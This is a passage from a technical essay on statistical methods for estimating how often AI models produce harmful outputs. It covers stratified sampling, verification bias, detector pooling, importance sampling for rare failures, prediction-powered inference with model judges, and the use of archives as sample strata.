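The best way to divide a fixed number of labels, known as Neyman allocation, is in proportion to each group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its outcomes. With the rates in the example, that would put about 1,770 of the 2,000 labels in the unflagged group and 230 in the flagged one, and would cut the standard error of the total by about a fifth. Checking more flagged conversations would help less, even though harm is more common there, because that group's margin of error is already only about 240.

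Reviewers' mistakes also matter most in the unflagged group. Wrongly marking one unflagged conversation as harmful would add 990 to the estimated total, compared with ten for the same mistake in the flagged group, so it is worth having a second and third reviewer check every positive that carries a large weight.

### When nobody checks the unflagged cases

Many teams review only the conversations their screen flags. In the example, they would learn that 20% of flags are correct, but not how many harmful conversations the screen misses. If they assumed that unflagged conversations were harmless, they would estimate the base rate at 0.2% and the screen's sensitivity at 100%.

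An evaluator who checks some unflagged cases will still get distorted error rates if they ignore how the sample was drawn. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes described this problem in 1983 for medical tests, where it arises because doctors are more likely to order a definitive examination for patients who test positive. The table compares the screen's error rates calculated directly from the 2,000 checked conversations with the rates calculated after weighting those conversations.

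| | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 99.5% (200 of 201) | 67% (2,000 of 2,990) |
| Specificity | 55.5% (999 of 1,799) | 99.2% (989,010 of 997,010) |

By the unweighted figures, the screen catches nearly everything but constantly raises false alarms, whereas by the weighted figures it seldom raises a false alarm but misses a third of the harm. The weighted sensitivity of 67% is very uncertain because it depends on the same single case, and it could be as low as 27% or as high as 99%.

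Begg and Greenes's correction assumes that, among cases with the same test result, whether a case is checked doesn't depend on whether it is positive. Random selection within each group guarantees this. If reviewers instead pick the unflagged conversations that look suspicious, they will find more harm than they would in a random sample, and weighting each conversation by 990 will overstate the total.

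### Pooling several detectors

Screening with one detector or one list of words concentrates the labelling on kinds of cases that somebody already knew about. Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, tried to find a wider range of cases with pooling, a technique from research on search engines. They trained five kinds of classifier on each of five older hate speech datasets, producing 25 detectors. They ran these on a large random collection of tweets, kept every tweet that any detector scored above a threshold, and drew a random sample from this pool for people to label.

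Of the 4,999 tweets in the final set, 14.1% were hateful. Rahman and colleagues put the share in random tweets at under 3%, so pooling was at least four times as efficient at finding hateful posts. An older dataset had reached 31%, but one user had written 96% of its racist tweets. Pooling also found hate that word lists miss, such as insults aimed at a group without any slur. Existing detection models did much worse on the new set. Labelling only the highest-scoring tweets gave less variety, so the researchers sampled at random from all tweets above the threshold.

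The gain from adding detectors depends on how much their misses overlap. Two detectors that each catch 70% of hateful posts will together catch 91% if their misses are unrelated, but only 70% if they miss the same posts. Detectors trained on the same five datasets probably miss many of the same posts.

Pooling alone does not give a base rate, because tweets that no detector scored above the threshold could not be selected. Researchers can correct this by treating the pool as the flagged group in the earlier example and drawing a second random sample from the remaining tweets. A better pool leaves fewer positives outside it, so those positives contribute less to the total and to its uncertainty.

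### Importance sampling for rare outputs

Even a good screen doesn't help much if a model fails once in 100 million replies, since there may be no failures to flag. Importance sampling deliberately generates cases from a different distribution, in which failures are common, and gives each case a weight to undo the change. If p(x) is the probability of case x in the target and q(x) is its probability in the altered distribution, then:

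failure rate = average over cases drawn from q of [p(x) / q(x), if x is a failure, and 0 otherwise]

Suppose one prompt in 100,000 is of a dangerous type, and a model fails on a tenth of those prompts and no others. Its failure rate is one in a million, so 1,000 random prompts would almost certainly include no failures. An evaluator who makes half of the 1,000 prompts dangerous would expect about 50 failures. Each failure is weighted by the dangerous type's true share of prompts divided by its share of the sample, which is 0.00001 / 0.5, or 0.00002. The estimated failure rate is then 50 × 0.00002 / 1,000, or one in a million.

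Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared methods for estimating how often a model would rank a particular token, or piece of text, as the most likely to come next. They used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial distributions of inputs. The true probabilities, which they measured with about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times. Two forms of importance sampling did best, followed by methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activity, and all of them beat random sampling.

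Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can be turned into importance sampling if the weights can be calculated. The weight for a red-team prompt requires p(x), the probability that an ordinary user would type that exact prompt. Wu and Hilton could calculate p(x) because they built their inputs from tokens drawn independently of one another, but there is no such formula for what people type. They suggest that a separate generative model could define the inputs, in which case the estimate would be only as good as that model's imitation of users.

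Later work mostly avoids this difficulty by fixing the prompt and estimating how often the model's replies to it are harmful. A language model assigns a probability to every reply it could give, so anyone with access to the model can calculate the sampling weights. Angell and colleagues did this with unsafe versions of models, which they made by adding a "steering" vector to each model's internal activity.

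The altered model must produce all the kinds of failure that the original does. If it almost never produces one kind, most estimates will miss it and be too low, while an occasional estimate will include it with an enormous weight and be far too high. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by training the altered model to make failures more likely without straying too far from the original. For the rarest events in their most easily checked setting, with probabilities below one in ten million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling, even after accounting for training. With 128 samples per estimate from GPT-2, a small, old model, 95% of the estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth.

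Two other methods don't need an altered model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, pause the original model at intervals while it writes many replies in parallel. They copy the partial replies that seem to be heading towards harm, drop some of the others, and adjust the replies' weights so that the total probability stays the same. They prove that the estimate is unbiased even if they guess poorly which replies are heading towards harm, though poor guesses make it less precise. Parulekar and Liu divide a rare event into a chain of more common steps, so that a one-in-a-billion event might become nine steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. Their method samples from a fitted approximation of the model's internal activity, and any error in the fit carries over to the result.

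All of these methods need access to the model's internals or output probabilities, which outside evaluators of commercial models seldom have. Only the methods of Wu and Hilton and of Parulekar and Liu specify which prompts to test. Angell and colleagues used fixed sets of prompts and left realistic ones for future work. A developer could get a failure rate for deployment by drawing prompts at random from real traffic, estimating the chance of a harmful reply to each, and averaging the results. That would measure rare replies to common prompts well, but it would miss a weakness that only one prompt in ten million triggers.

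### Combining human and machine labels

Prediction-powered inference starts from a model judge's verdicts on a large number of cases and uses human labels on a small random sample of them to correct the judge's errors:

estimate = judge's average on all cases + average of (human label − judge's label) on the sample

Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that survey statisticians had the same formula in 1976. A newer version, PPI++, multiplies the judge's contribution by a number λ, which the evaluator chooses to make the estimate as precise as possible:

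estimate = human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on all cases − judge's average on the sample)

With λ at 1 this is the original formula, and with λ at 0 it doesn't use the judge's scores. The human labels correct for the judge's errors, so a bad judge makes the interval wider but not invalid, as long as the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population, nobody trained or tuned the judge on the labelled ones, and there are enough labels for the interval's approximation to work.

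When judged cases far outnumber labelled ones, the best choice of λ makes each human label as informative as about 1 / (1 − r²) labels used alone, where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) tested the method on 568 conversations from a safety benchmark. Experts rated 52.5% of them risky, the judge rated 65.5% risky, and r was 0.59. In that test, 100 expert labels combined with the judge's verdicts were as informative as 143 to 157 expert labels alone. The judge's verdicts alone gave narrow intervals that almost never contained the right answer.

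The gain shrinks when harm is rare, because false alarms outnumber the judge's correct flags. The screen in the earlier example, used as the judge, would have a correlation of only 0.36 with the human labels. The next table compares ways of allocating 2,000 human labels among those million conversations, assuming the estimated rates of harm in the two groups are correct.

| Design | Harmful cases labelled | Standard error of the total | Worth how many random labels |
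|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 6 | 1,220 | 2,000 |
| Random sample with the original correction (λ = 1) | 6 | 2,110 | 670 |
| Random sample with PPI++ (λ = 0.2) | 6 | 1,140 | 2,300 |
| 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged | 201 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 230 flagged and 1,770 unflagged | 47 | 790 | 4,800 |

The original formula makes the estimate worse here because it adds noise from the judge's many false alarms. PPI++ helps a little. Using the same flags to choose which conversations people read helps much more. The equal split also yields 201 harmful examples for evaluating other detectors.

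Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, found something similar with real labels. They used three sets of human preferences between chatbot answers and one set of judgements on whether 19 question-answering systems had supported their answers with evidence. They sorted the cases into ten bins by the judge's score, sampled each bin in proportion to its size and averaged the human labels. This design was hard to improve on, and adding the best fixed correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%. Sampling some bins more heavily sometimes helped more, but it could make the estimate worse when the judge was confident about cases on which people's verdicts varied. A developer who trusted the screen in the example and checked hardly any unflagged conversations would make the same mistake.

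Published confidence intervals can also be too narrow. Liu and colleagues used a first round of labels to allocate the rest, then pooled both rounds. Their nominal 95% intervals for the question-answering systems contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. Merad and colleagues suggest at least 50 labels per group, which is sensible for a risk near 50%. But 50 cases from the unflagged group would contain no harm 95% of the time, and the standard formula would then estimate that group's risk as zero, with no uncertainty.

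Most uses so far concern chatbot rankings, where neither answer is a rare event. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to judge pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-5.2's verdicts matched people's 68% of the time, so the paper trained classifiers to predict which of the verdicts people would share. Most methods assume that earlier votes don't influence which models people compare next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends these methods to rankings in which earlier votes do have that influence.

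### Who can draw the sample?

A developer can sample its own traffic at random, but usually not all of it. Conversations it excludes for privacy or contractual reasons have an inclusion probability of zero. As with kinds of case missing from an archive, the sample can't put bounds on the failure rate in these conversations, so an estimate for all traffic requires other information about them. If its agreements with users allow it, the developer could have an automated judge count flags in the excluded conversations without anyone reading them, and assume that the judge's error rates are the same as in the sampled traffic.

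Outside evaluators rarely have production logs to sample. Public collections such as WildChat contain real prompts, but they aren't a random sample of any product's current traffic. An evaluator could instead give the developer grading instructions to run on a random sample of its traffic, and the developer would return only totals. The evaluator would also need to know the population size, the exclusions and the inclusion probabilities, and ideally have some way to check that the sample was random.

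Traffic also changes after sampling. A sample from March gives the failure rate for March, and human labels from March may not correct a judge's verdicts on conversations in June. According to Merad and colleagues, the assumption that the labeled conversations match the judged ones is the one evaluators break most often. Small weekly samples are therefore more useful than one large sample a year, but repeated checks make false alarms more likely. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, run independently each week, has a 93% chance of producing at least one in a year.

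Merad and colleagues' software uses intervals that stay valid however often someone checks them. Because the software tracks the average since monitoring began, a long stable period can hide a recent change. If a failure rate of 0.3% doubled after 40 weeks, the running average would be only 0.36% ten weeks later. Averaging only recent data makes the monitor respond faster to changes.

### Making an archive part of the sample

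An archive can serve as one stratum if its cases belong to the target population and the evaluator can identify them within it. Suppose people post 1,000,000 checkable claims in a month, and a fact-checking desk rates 500 of them and finds 460 false. The evaluator then draws 2,000 claims at random from the other 999,500 and finds 100 false. Each archived claim counts once and each randomly drawn claim counts about 500 times, so the estimated number of false claims is 460 + 49,975, or about 5% of the total.

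The archive supplies less than 1% of that estimate and barely affects the fact-checking model's overall sensitivity. If the model catches 90% of the archived falsehoods and 75 of the 100 others, its weighted sensitivity is 75.1%. The archive is valuable because it shows how the model does on prominent falsehoods, for which a random sample would be useless. It also affects overall sensitivity more when claims are weighted by how often people see them. If the archived falsehoods received 20% of all views of false claims, and the model did equally well on popular and obscure claims within each group, its sensitivity per view would be 78%.

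Archives rarely document enough for this. The most useful addition would be a record of how many cases staff screened and how many passed each stage. A desk that recorded screening 10,000 claims in a week, shortlisting 200, investigating 40 and publishing 25 could work out what share of claims each stage removed. It should also keep the 15 investigations it did not publish, with their verdicts, since these would supply some of the true and borderline claims that archives lack.

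If staff recorded a short code for why they chose each claim, evaluators could separate claims chosen because they were prominent from those chosen because they seemed false. Red teams could likewise record whether a prompt came from a planned list or from a search that stopped when the model failed. They could also save every failure and a random 5% of acceptable replies, counting each saved acceptable reply as 20. Evaluators could then estimate the failure rate across all of the team's attempts, using little extra storage.

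However, recording how many claims editors reject, and why, doesn't give each claim a known probability of selection. If staff always reject claims that sound true, those claims have no chance of entering the archive. The desk would also have to investigate a small random sample of rejected claims. Twenty a week would come to about 1,000 a year, enough to estimate a base rate of 5% to within about 1.4 percentage points.

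Incident databases are harder to convert because nobody has a list of all the AI uses the incidents came from. Their editors could still record the reports they reject and the searches they run, which would help distinguish a rise in incidents from a rise in submissions. A developer with usage logs could go further by finding the conversations behind a reported incident, adding them to a stratum of known failures, and randomly sampling the rest of its traffic.
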